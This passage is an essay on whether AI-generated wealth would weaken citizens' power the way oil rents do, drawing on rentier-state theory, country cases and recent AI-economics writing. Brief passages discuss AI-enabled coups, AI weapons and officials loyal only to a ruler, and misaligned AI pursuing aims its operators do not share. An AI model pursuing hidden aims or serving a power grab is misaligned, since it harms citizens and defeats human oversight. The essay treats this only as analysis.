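# How wealth from AI differs from wealth from oil, and what that means for citizens' power

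## How oil money is thought to free rulers from their citizens

The political resource curse is the claim that income from natural resources, especially oil, makes governments less accountable to their citizens. Scholars of the Middle East developed the idea from 1970 onward to explain why the region's oil exporters had grown rich without becoming democratic. Some writers, including Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine in The Intelligence Curse, expect artificial intelligence (AI) to have a similar effect. They argue that if machines do most paid work, a state could live on the profits of AI companies and have little need of its people as workers or taxpayers. How well the comparison holds depends on which features of oil income make governments less accountable, and on whether income from AI shares them.

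### Rent and the rentier state

Rent, in economics, is income beyond what it takes to keep a resource, worker or firm in its present use. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70, and finding, pumping and shipping it costs $20, including an ordinary return on investment. The owner would have produced the barrel for $20, so the other $50 is rent. According to Our World in Data, the World Bank estimates national figures similarly, by subtracting a commodity's average production cost from its price and multiplying the result by the quantity produced. Oil rents came to about 24 percent of Oman's economy in 2021, down from 79 percent in 1979, according to World Bank figures reproduced on the data page *Oil revenue*. The world average in 2021 was under 3 percent.

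This kind of rent depends little on anyone's effort. If the world price in the example doubles to $140, the rent more than doubles, to $120, even though nobody in the exporting country is working any harder.

The economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, most of his essay dealt with industrial development, but Mahdavy argued briefly at the end that a government with such an income could expand without taxing its citizens and could afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

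Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani turned this remark into a theory in a volume they edited in 1987. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) lists four features of a rentier state: rents dominate its economy, the rents come from abroad, only a few people produce them while everyone else distributes or spends them, and the government is the main recipient.

The foreign source matters because rent from abroad can support a country that produces little else. When a landlord collects rent at home, someone else in the country has to produce the income that pays it, so there must be a productive economy, which the state can tax. Beblawi also requires that few people take part in earning the rent. A country that lives on tourism also profits from a gift of nature, but it is not a rentier state if most of its people help earn the money.

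The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted the description closely. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and at least 95 percent of their exports, while 2 to 3 percent of the labor force produced and distributed it. Luciani called such states allocative, because they mainly hand out income, and contrasted them with productive states, which have to raise income from their own economies.

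### From oil revenue to weak accountability

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) separated the claims about oil states into distinct causal links and tested them. Three of the links work through the government's budget, and the comparison with AI relies mainly on those three.

The oldest argument concerns taxes. Historians of early modern England and France have argued that people demanded representation when monarchs tried to raise taxes. A ruler with oil can avoid taxing the population, and people who pay no taxes have less reason to ask where the money goes. The evidence for this is mixed. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross cites, found that heavy taxation in the region had produced revolts but hardly any pressure for democracy. In support of the argument, Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes a field experiment by Laura Paler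 in the Indonesian district of Blora. A "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more closely, but a "windfall" treatment did not.

Oil revenue also lets rulers spend money to keep citizens politically quiet. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, began buying land from notable families at prices that, according to Beblawi, had hardly any relation to the market. Other Gulf states copied the system, and citizens across the region could reasonably expect a government job. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes the result as an "authoritarian bargain", in which citizens received welfare, jobs and security and kept out of politics in return. Ross also describes governments using their money to stop independent business groups and associations from forming.

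Rulers can also use oil money for repression. Citizens of an oil state may want democracy as much as people elsewhere but fail to get it because their government can afford larger security forces. In the Republic of Congo, for instance, the oil boom of the 1990s paid for a bigger army and a special presidential guard.

Ross also considered whether oil hinders democracy through its effect on society, rather than on the government's budget. Growth from oil may draw few people into industry and services, and so may not create the skilled, independent workforce that has pressed for democracy elsewhere.

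Ross tested this with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries whose fuel exports made up a larger share of their economy scored lower on a ten-point democracy scale five years later, after allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. A state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points.

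The results for the individual links were weaker. If low taxes explain the harm oil does, adding a measure of taxation to the model should shrink oil's estimated effect. It did, by 17 percent, though the influence of taxes faded within two or three years. A measure of government spending shrank the oil effect by 7 percent, and military spending by 6 percent. Ross calls these results suggestive because the data were patchy. They leave most of the estimated effect unexplained, which makes it hard to say which features of oil another kind of income must share for the argument to apply to it.

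### Six properties of oil

When Ross added exports of food and other farm products to the model, they showed no antidemocratic effect. Like oil, they are raw materials that a country sells abroad, but they yield little rent, the money goes mostly to private growers, and the work employs a large part of the population. So exporting raw materials is not enough to produce this effect. The argument depends on six properties of oil income.

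- The rents are large. They can pay for most of a government, which makes low taxes possible and leaves money over for patronage and police.
- The rents last. Nature limits the supply of cheap oil, so the surplus is a scarcity rent, unlike a quasi-rent, which disappears once rivals catch up or the asset wears out. A ruler who expects decades of income can let the tax office decay.
- Few people work in the industry. A small workforce is cheap to keep content, and the rest of the population cannot threaten the revenue by refusing to work.
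- The location is fixed. An oil field cannot move abroad to escape a tax or a seizure, so whoever holds the ground takes the income. Carles Boix, one of the theorists in Ross's later review, suggests that this also makes elites resist democracy harder, because they cannot take their wealth elsewhere.
- The state owns the oil, or at least captures most of the rent. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, argue that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries nationalized the industry and took over rents that had gone to foreign firms.
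- The buyers are foreign. A ruler who lets the population grow poor does not lose customers.

These properties support different parts of the argument. If rents were large but brief, a ruler could spend money to prevent unrest for a few years, but would then need taxpayers again. If the rents were large and lasting but went to private companies, the government would have to tax those companies, which could bargain with it. If the buyers lived in the country, impoverishing them would reduce the government's revenue. An income that lacked one of these properties might therefore still weaken citizens, but in fewer ways than oil does.

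### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Outcomes vary widely even when all six properties are present. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler from that decade on. In Oman, child deaths per thousand live births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people there still lived in abject poverty.

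Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's spend oil money on their people because they fear being overthrown. Oman's first oil-rich ruler, Sultan Said, spent little on his people, much as the bleakest theories predict. The 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. Said thought schools were dangerous. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. By then Marxist rebels in the southern region of Dhofar aimed to take over the whole country. In July 1970, with the rebels gaining ground, the sultan's son Qaboos seized power with British backing. By 1971 public spending had more than doubled, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil income was growing so fast that Qaboos could strengthen the army at the same time.

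One case with heavy British involvement is weak evidence, so Eibl and Hertog looked for the same pattern worldwide. In oil-rich countries where a mass movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary-school enrollment over the next 15 years was about 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich countries without such a threat. Separatist revolts had no comparable effect, presumably because schools and clinics do not placate people who want to secede.

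Omanis got schools and clinics out of this, but not control of the government. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil prefer welfare to political reform because welfare costs them little and leaves them in charge. Neglect and powerlessness are therefore separate dangers. People in Equatorial Guinea suffered both, while Omanis largely escaped neglect.

Norway avoided both. The Intelligence Curse quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when oil was found, the country had already been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with working courts, an active press and little corruption. Oil also supplies only about 30 percent of Norwegian state revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, so the government never stopped depending on other income.

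Ross found no discernible harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States, and in the statistical model the estimated harm is smaller in richer countries. If a country of 20 million people started to export $10 billion of oil a year, it would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale within five years if its initial income were $800 per person, but only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Ross's later review concludes that the most robust effect of oil is to keep existing autocracies in place, while studies of its effect on democracies disagree: some find that oil stabilizes them, others that it has no effect, and a few that it helps to bring down poorer ones. Oil states therefore provide better evidence about how autocrats keep power than about how citizens of established democracies lose control of their governments.

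Scholars also dispute how large the curse is. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long historical periods and found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. Smith and Waldner argue that any curse is largely limited to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Frankel (2026), in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, doubts that the United States has a resource curse, but that doubt is mainly about whether oil and gas crowd out other industries, and only secondarily about politics.

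### The layers that produce AI

With oil, most of the rent comes from owning the reserve in the ground. AI services come from a chain of industries called the AI stack. At the bottom is energy, since the computers need a great deal of electricity. Toolmakers build the machines that factories use to make specialized chips. Data center operators house thousands of these chips and sell compute, meaning the chips and the running time to train and operate AI models. Developers use compute to train a model. The result is a file of numbers, called the model weights, which anyone who obtains it can copy. Application companies build products on top, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service agent. One customer's subscription helps pay for every layer, and the layers belong to different firms, often in different countries. A layer with many competing suppliers may earn almost no rent while the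 one next to it earns a great deal, so AI could resemble oil closely at one layer and hardly at all at another.

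## The case that AI wealth is as dangerous as oil wealth, or more so

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine think it matters little which layer of the AI stack earns the rent, as long as no layer needs many people. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue that AI has more in common with coal or oil than with the plow or the computer. Building it takes immense capital, so they expect a few players to control it: the companies that develop the models, the states where those companies operate, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity. Once AI does most work better and more cheaply than people can, none of these players will depend on ordinary people for revenue.

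Some evidence supports the point about capital. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), AI's computing needs have concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, meaning influence over the agencies that are supposed to regulate them.

The argument rests on a theory that states and companies treat people well because people either bring in money or can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens earn more, so it pays for schools, roads and courts. If machines earn the money instead, that reason disappears. Drago and Laine give the example of teachers. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that will never tax the pupils' wages has no financial reason to fund the school. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of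 the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine expect AI to push that figure toward the share that oil states get from oil.

Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, but it is less clear who would buy from AI companies if most people had no wages. Drago and Laine answer that companies and states could trade land, energy, compute and robots with one another, until much of the economy runs without human consumers. No economy has worked this way, and until one does, mass unemployment would reduce AI companies' sales.

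The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. If nurses, builders and managers keep earning wages, governments will keep taxing them. Drago and Laine concede that incentives alone don't determine what a society will do, because cultures and institutions change slowly. But they think incentives shape societies in the long run.

When Drago first posted the argument on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that advanced AI might be an actor with drives of its own, and so not a resource in the usual sense. Drago replied that AI would create incentives much like those of the resource curse even if it did not literally behave like a resource. This is a fair reply, and it means that many differences between oil and AI don't matter to the argument. But the properties that made oil politically useful to rulers still matter, because they determine whether the money reaches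 the government and how long it keeps coming.

Simon Lermen, commenting on *The Intelligence Curse: An Essay Series*, doubted the standard account of the resource curse. He argued that Norway and Congo differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot prove that good institutions made the difference. The authors replied by citing the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued in 1997 that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, so that countries living on the same export end up with similar states. But Karl made an exception for countries that had done significant state-building before the export began. The United States and China both had large, capable states long before they had AI industries, so Karl's theory supports the comparison between AI and oil less than the authors suggest.

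### What governments need citizens for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a broader starting point. It argues that governments serve their people partly because of elections and partly because they cannot function without those people. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which pushed them to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law for economic reasons, and the paper considers this a large part of why both countries became democracies two generations later.

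Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as examples of what happens when a government's need for its citizens weakens, and they expect AI to weaken it in the same way. As AI systems produce more of a country's output, they also generate more of its tax revenue, and the government gains less from having skilled, productive citizens.

This could happen without anyone going hungry. In the milder of their scenarios, which would be closer to Oman than to Equatorial Guinea, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but the government has less and less reason to give voters what they ask for.

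*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. The paper overstates the oil precedent by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Oman. A tax on AI would also give governments exactly the kind of income that is dangerous according to this argument. Passing the tax early would help only if the law also settled who gets the money.

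### An income that does not run out

Oil rulers know that the wells may run dry or that buyers may switch to other energy. Drago and Laine think this prospect does citizens some good. Saudi Arabia is trying to build up businesses outside oil under its Vision 2030 plan, and they think this is connected to the kingdom's attempts to reform its treatment of women during the same period. Nobody can use up AI, so a government living on it would have little reason to develop industries that employ people.

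But AI's profits may not last, even if AI itself does. Wheat, for example, does not run out, yet it makes few governments rich. The argument works only if the same few companies stay ahead through every new generation of models, as Drago expects.

The prospect that a resource will run out may never have protected citizens much either. The discussion of the essay series includes a quoted account of nineteenth-century Peru, which lived on guano, the bird droppings that farmers used as fertilizer. A British observer wrote in 1883 that a wise government would have treated this income as temporary. Peru's government abolished other taxes and spent as though the guano would last forever. If rulers ignore the prospect of running out, citizens lose little when wealth comes from a source without that limit.

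### Replacing soldiers and officials

An oil ruler still needs armed forces, whose members can disobey orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot treat its security forces too badly, or the part of the population it recruits them from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. But 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that AI-controlled weapons might follow orders unscrupulously, with no possibility of mutiny. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) adds that leaders could replace staff throughout government with an AI workforce loyal only to them.

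Fear of a revolt led Oman's rulers to provide schools and clinics. Drago and Laine argue that AI removes this incentive. If surveillance can spot nearly every threat early, and cheap drones can defeat an armed uprising, a ruler has much less reason to fear a revolt.

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology and that the purchases succeeded in quelling it. This technology makes human police more effective, but the research does not show that a state could do without them.

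Officials can also protect citizens, because they use judgment when they apply the law and occasionally bend a cruel rule. AI systems, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. That would make them attractive to a ruler as replacements for officials, but citizens would lose this protection.

Myerson (2026) makes a related argument, without mentioning oil, in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. In the twentieth century, a growing share of people worked in the offices that run large organizations, and Myerson thinks this educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could now do much of that work, leaving fewer people in charge of larger organizations. Ross suspected that oil wealth fails to create an independent, skilled workforce, while on Myerson's account AI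 could shrink one that already exists. Myerson proposes taxing AI and spending the money on educating people.

The argument about soldiers and officials assumes that the machines will obey whoever is in charge. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes this. It argues that authoritarian states rule largely by threat and that threats do not work on machines, so autonomous AI would make these states less secure just as the number of redundant and disaffected citizens was growing. That may be right, but if a ruler lost control of armed machines, citizens would not necessarily gain it. Davidson and colleagues have a better reply for democracies. They propose rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and giving several parties enough power to prevent a coup, though an autocrat seems to have little reason to agree to any of this.

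### Machines that keep improving

Drago and Laine expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil because AI models become more capable every year, while a barrel of oil does no more work today than it did in 1970. The industry in an oil state employs few people, but everyone else can still do useful work, and a government that runs short of money can start to tax them. AI that kept improving would remove this fallback by taking over one job after another.

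Carvalho adds that people's skills at work may decline as AI improves. AlphaCode, a programming system from Google DeepMind, did about as well as the median contestant in coding competitions, and its 2023 successor beat 85 percent of contestants. A high school student who reads this has less reason to learn to code. If enough students give up, the same system might beat 95 percent of the next cohort without having improved. Employers would then adopt it more widely, and even fewer people would learn to code.

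Carvalho also reports a counterexample. After the AI program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human players studied AI systems' moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. There is also good evidence that AI makes people more productive in customer support and software development. But these are cases of people learning from AI or working with it, so they provide little evidence about AI that works without people. The argument applies to physical jobs only if robots catch up as well, and Drago and Laine acknowledge that people might be paid for manual labor for a while.

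One reader of Drago's original essay accepted that AI would improve but was more hopeful about the result. The reader argued that as AI makes goods cheaper, giving everyone a decent life costs less, so a few owners who cared even slightly about other people might be enough to provide it. This could well prevent mass poverty, but citizens would depend on the owners' goodwill and gain no power.

### Every leading economy at once

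The resource curse has affected some countries, while others have continued to depend on their people's work. With AI, there might be no leading economy that still does. Software can spread across borders quickly, and Carvalho thinks a few companies in Silicon Valley and China could dominate the industry worldwide.

A government that tried to treat its people better could then lose ground to rival states. Drago and Laine argue that if a country taxed its AI companies to fund a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), it could fall behind rivals that let their companies spend the money on better models. Kulveit and colleagues see the same pressure in defense and administration, where states that insist on human decision-makers might lose out to those that do not.

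Whether this matters depends on how heavy the burden would be. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of the US economy. If AI made that economy ten times as large, maintaining everyone's current consumption would take roughly 7 percent of it. That would decide the outcome only in a very close race. But this calculation holds only if necessities stay affordable, and Kulveit and colleagues think they might not. AI operations would need land, energy and raw materials, and could bid up their prices until many people could no longer pay for basics, even as total output grew.

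In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that the competition would be so fierce, because only a few states and companies lead in AI. Their leaders deal with one another repeatedly, which makes lasting cooperation easier, and AI itself could help them coordinate. In the essay-series discussion, the authors reply that perfect coordination between the American and Chinese governments might just produce two oligarchies ruling over everyone else. Such an agreement would let governments spend more on their citizens but give them no reason to do so.

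### Competition in place of rent

Another LessWrong reader thought that competition made AI quite unlike oil, and probably worse for ordinary people. Oil is already in the ground, and its owner knows roughly what it is worth. An AI company always has rivals trying to build something stronger or cheaper, so on this view it must spend everything it earns on staying ahead, and nobody gets to be a rentier. The commenter added that a rentier would at least ignore a poor person's potato field, whereas companies fighting to survive might want the land.

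If this prediction is right, AI would not weaken accountability in most of the ways that oil revenue does, because competition would leave no rents for a government to use to replace taxes, buy loyalty or pay for police. The danger would instead come from companies competing with people for the things they need to live. The commenter assumed that no single company would take the lead and permanently shut out its rivals. The prediction also depends on governments not intervening. As long as courts enforce property rights, a company that wants the potato field has to buy it, and the owner benefits from higher bids. People who rent their homes and own no land would not have this protection.

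A critic of the essay series objected that economic pressures of this kind are weak and slow, and that people are more likely to lose control through AI-enabled coups, propaganda and lobbying. The authors conceded that organizations that spend on people often take a long time to lose out to those that do not. But they argued that calendar time may be the wrong measure, and that coups and lobbying become easier once most people have no economic role. The second argument is stronger because it holds even if economic pressure alone never becomes decisive.

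### Colonized societies as the precedent

Carvalho describes a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome. In this scenario, AI companies with government backing and light regulation buy up suppliers and raise prices for businesses that have reorganized around AI and can no longer do without it. Eventually the companies merge with the security state. Carvalho finds the closest precedent in indigenous societies under colonial rule, rather than in the oil states.

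The rich would then stop needing everyone else. A feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and peasants to grow food, and owed the peasants protection in return, but a family with capable robots might need nobody. Today a rich family might own a car factory, sell the cars and spend the profits on food, clothes and servants, paying tax at several points. In Carvalho's example, the family converts the factory to make robots, which then farm its land and do its housework. The family no longer buys or sells anything, so the government has no transactions to tax.

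This is almost the reverse of an oil state, where the ruler controls a full treasury. The government in Carvalho's scenario is short of money, and the economy might even shrink by conventional measures. Citizens would still lose power, but to owners who could do without the government too.

Carvalho fears that where AI destroys jobs, people will also lose the skills, habits and role models they pass on to their children, and compares this to what happened in colonized societies. Colonial authorities took land and children, and attacked rituals, hunting, fishing and traditional political institutions. Many communities could no longer live as they had for thousands of years, and they also struggled to find a place in the new economy. The harms are more alike than their causes, because colonizers broke up these societies deliberately and from outside, whereas citizens of a democracy would face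 automation with votes, property and courts of their own.

The early steps also require the leading companies to have a moat, something that stops rivals from catching up. Carvalho considers what would happen without one, which seemed more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model in January 2025. If powerful AI were cheap to build and run anywhere, the leading companies would lose much of their hold over the economy, though large profits might shift to companies that sell applications. The break between the rich and everyone else could still happen, because it depends on machines replacing human labor, not on who sells the machines.

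### How many people would lose power

Kulveit and colleagues go further than Drago and Laine and warn that humanity as a whole could lose control. In notes he calls very rough, Davidson accepts that states may stop serving most citizens once citizens' labor has no value, and that power may then pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. But he sees little reason to think this group would also lose power unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their operators do not share. People would still own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax these at more than 50 percent. Davidson guesses that humanity losing power with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

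This is a good objection to the claim about humanity, but it offers little reassurance to ordinary citizens. In Equatorial Guinea, the president and a small entourage also kept their power while almost everyone else had none.

Davidson also expects a gradual loss of power to leave time for a response, since people will understand the problem much better once it has begun. But *Position* argues for an early token tax on the grounds that governments will have stopped caring by then. Which view is right depends on whether citizens notice the change while their votes and work still give them power.

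## The case that the comparison with oil overstates the danger

Even if AI becomes as powerful as Drago and Laine expect, it may not affect politics as oil does. Oil weakens citizens because it provides a large and lasting income, comes from a fixed place, employs few people, belongs to the state and is sold to foreigners. AI lacks several of these properties, so a government with a rich AI industry need not neglect its citizens as some oil states have.

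Most of the objections deny that AI wealth shares a particular property of oil wealth. Oil rents last because nobody can make more cheap oil, but an AI company's rivals can build a similar model and charge less for it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes the technology executive Matt Rogers, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". An oil field also keeps producing with a small crew, while an AI developer has to keep improving its models and so depends on skilled researchers who could leave.

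Other objections concern who gets the money. Whoever controls an oil field takes its income, but no single ruler controls all the chip factories, toolmakers and data centers that AI relies on, which are spread across several countries. The state usually owns the oil, whereas private shareholders own the leading AI companies, so governments receive only what they can tax. And while an oil field can't be moved, an AI company can book its profits in a low-tax country.

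The objections about competition and private ownership can't both apply in full. If rivals compete the profits away, private owners have little to keep or move abroad, so the objection about private ownership depends on the profits surviving. But in either case the government receives less than an oil state does, which is enough to weaken the comparison.

Even oil doesn't always crowd out other industries. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, cites Australia, Chile, Norway and the United States as examples. Where other industries survive, people keep their jobs and the government keeps its other taxpayers. That is less reassuring for AI, because AI earns money partly by doing the work of other industries' employees.

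Many of the worst-governed oil states were already poor or had weak institutions before they found oil. One reader of Drago's essay pointed out that it is easier to keep people poor than to take away an income they already have, and easier never to build a school than to close one. I think this is one of the better objections, because people in the countries that lead in AI already have a great deal that would have to be taken away.

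### Jobs that people might keep

If people keep working, governments will keep needing them. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports several economists' views on whether they will. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person.) Daniel Susskind of King's College London thinks society might choose to keep some jobs for humans. People may prefer a human artist, teacher or psychologist, and may feel a human ought to be involved in medicine and politics. Susskind accepts these limits on automation could shift as AI improves. They also protect jobs only if somebody can still pay for the work.

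Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Donghyun Suh of the Bank of Korea have modeled how automation affects wages. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Even if some tasks remain too complex for AI, wages can collapse when automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers need new jobs and new jobs require investment.

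For now, governments in rich countries have a strong reason to avoid that outcome. By Dorrell's figures, taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent of British revenue. Mass unemployment would cut that revenue just as more people needed support. An oil state, by contrast, can lose most of its private-sector jobs without losing much revenue.

Workers in these countries can still resist automation. American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 to demand a total ban on automated gates, cranes and trucks. They didn't get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. Both groups had leverage because employers still needed them. Their strikes show that workers can slow automation, but not that they would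 have any leverage after it.

### Who pays for AI

Finally, oil's buyers are foreign. Skeptics argue that AI companies, unlike oil rulers, need prosperous citizens because their sales depend, directly or indirectly, on ordinary people having money to spend.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item about the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Most of its revenue therefore came from buyers at home, whereas an oil exporter sells mainly to foreign buyers. A small country with a leading AI company would be closer to the oil pattern, since most of the company's customers would probably be abroad.

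Little of Anthropic's revenue comes directly from households. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, reports that usage-based charges brought in 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21 percent. Some subscribers are also businesses. About 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year supplied 74 percent of revenue over that period, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* puts the share of revenue from business customers at more than 80 percent.

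Anthropic is not typical in this respect. MediaPost cites a forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Google's Gemini. Households may well matter more to OpenAI and Google than to Anthropic.

AI companies that sell to businesses still depend on households. A supermarket that pays for AI to plan its deliveries gets the money from shoppers. If the shoppers lose their wages, the supermarket sells less and eventually has less to spend on AI. Consumer spending makes up most of the American economy, so a large part of what businesses pay for AI must ultimately come from households, although no company's accounts show how much.

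But it might be a long time before this dependence restrains anyone. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these payments came to less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses in the third quarter. These companies could triple their spending on Claude and hardly notice, even in a year when their own sales were falling. If Claude replaced staff, falling sales might even lead them to spend more on it.

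A company that replaces its workers with AI keeps all the savings, while the loss of the workers' spending is spread across every business they used to buy from. So each company can gain by automating even if together they are destroying their own market. A government that taxes the whole economy would see the total loss, so the human-demand objection is more convincing about governments than about companies.

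### Trade between owners

Drago and Laine accept that companies might need human consumers for a while. They expect most businesses that serve the public, such as café chains, to fade as their customers run out of money, while landlords and energy companies earn more than ever. But they reply that production follows the goals of whoever has the resources. States want territory and security, and rich individuals might want to settle Mars, excavate the oceans or live in great luxury. These goals could require enormous amounts of energy, computing and machinery, which the owners could buy from one another.

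A small example shows when this reply works. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output. Households buy 70, and companies, wealthy owners and the government buy the other 30. Automation then removes most wages, so households can afford only 20. The government takes a quarter of all spending in tax.

| | Households buy | Owners, companies and government buy | Total | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
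| Before automation | 70 | 30 | 100 | 25 |
| Others buy no more than before | 20 | 30 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Others buy what households no longer can | 20 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| The same shares, with four times the output | 80 | 320 | 400 | 100 |

If the owners buy no more than before, total demand falls by half. AI companies lose sales and the government loses half its revenue, so both have a reason to get money back to people. In this respect, the skeptics are right that AI is quite unlike oil.

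If the owners spend the extra 50 units on data centers, robots and rockets, demand moves from households to the owners without falling. Tax revenue stays at 25, provided the government can tax the owners' spending as easily as it taxed everyone else's. Households have lost more than two thirds of what they used to buy, but nobody with power is any poorer. Rich owners at home would then serve the same purpose for a government as foreign buyers of oil.

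In the last row, households are better off than at the start, because a fifth of a much larger economy is more than 70 units. But the other buyers now account for 80 percent of spending, so businesses and the government have much less reason to care what ordinary people want. Something similar happened in Oman, where people received schools and clinics without gaining control of the government.

The demand objection therefore depends on whether owners would spend that much. AI companies already do a very large amount of trade with each other. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Sacra's figures, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and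 infrastructure. Some of the money circulates among the same companies. Google invests in Anthropic, sells Claude through its cloud service and is due to receive at least $121.3 billion for hosting. Amazon and Microsoft are also investors, suppliers and sellers, and marketplaces run by the three companies brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year.

This is still a long way from an economy without consumers. Anthropic has promised to pay for compute until 2045, but many of its customers pay as they go and could stop. At the end of September, its contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion, a tiny fraction of its commitments. Investors and suppliers are betting that outside customers will keep buying. Without those customers, the companies would need another reason to keep building data centers for one another, and nobody has yet shown that a goal such as settling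 Mars would be enough.

Even if Drago and Laine are right about where the economy ends up, getting there could be difficult. A factory that makes family cars can't quickly switch to making mining robots, and its owner might go bankrupt first. Demand could fall for years before new buyers replaced the old ones. Governments would lose revenue during those years, which would give them a financial reason to support household incomes. Citizens would therefore probably have their best chance of securing a lasting share of the wealth before the shift was complete.

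### Losing power without an oil-like state

If all the skeptics' objections hold, governments would be unlikely to have a lasting flow of AI money that freed them from taxing their people. That removes one reason to fear for citizens' power, but citizens could still lose it in other ways.

Strong competition between AI companies would make it harder for a few of them to dominate the economy. But as Carvalho points out, elites could still stop needing other people's labor, and people could still give up learning skills. Competition might even speed up both changes by making AI cheap.

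Some of the differences from oil could cause their own problems. If companies can move their profits abroad, a government may be unable to support people who have lost their jobs. Dorrell warns that if it does manage to tax a few private companies heavily, its decisions may come to reflect a narrower set of corporate interests. Citizens could lose out in both cases, even though neither government would be living on rents as Kuwait's does.

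A skeptic might say that factory machinery is a better comparison than oil. Private companies owned the machines and sold much of the output to the public. Carvalho notes that industrialization caused so much upheaval that governments feared revolution, and that all the advanced economies responded by building welfare states, with pensions, unemployment insurance and public schools. If AI follows this precedent, citizens might end up with more than they had before.

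But the comparison with industrial machines may also be misleading. Those machines took over manual tasks, and people moved into work that required more thought. Carvalho doubts that there is any higher kind of work to move into once AI can do the thinking. Workers could also bargain with factory owners because the factories could not run without them, and they would not have that power in a fully automated economy.

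## Do AI profits last, or does competition wear them away?

AI profits would have to last as long as oil profits for a government to rely on them the way oil rulers rely on oil. How long they last depends on whether they come from a shortage that nobody can end or from a lead that rivals can close.

### Scarcity rent and quasi-rent

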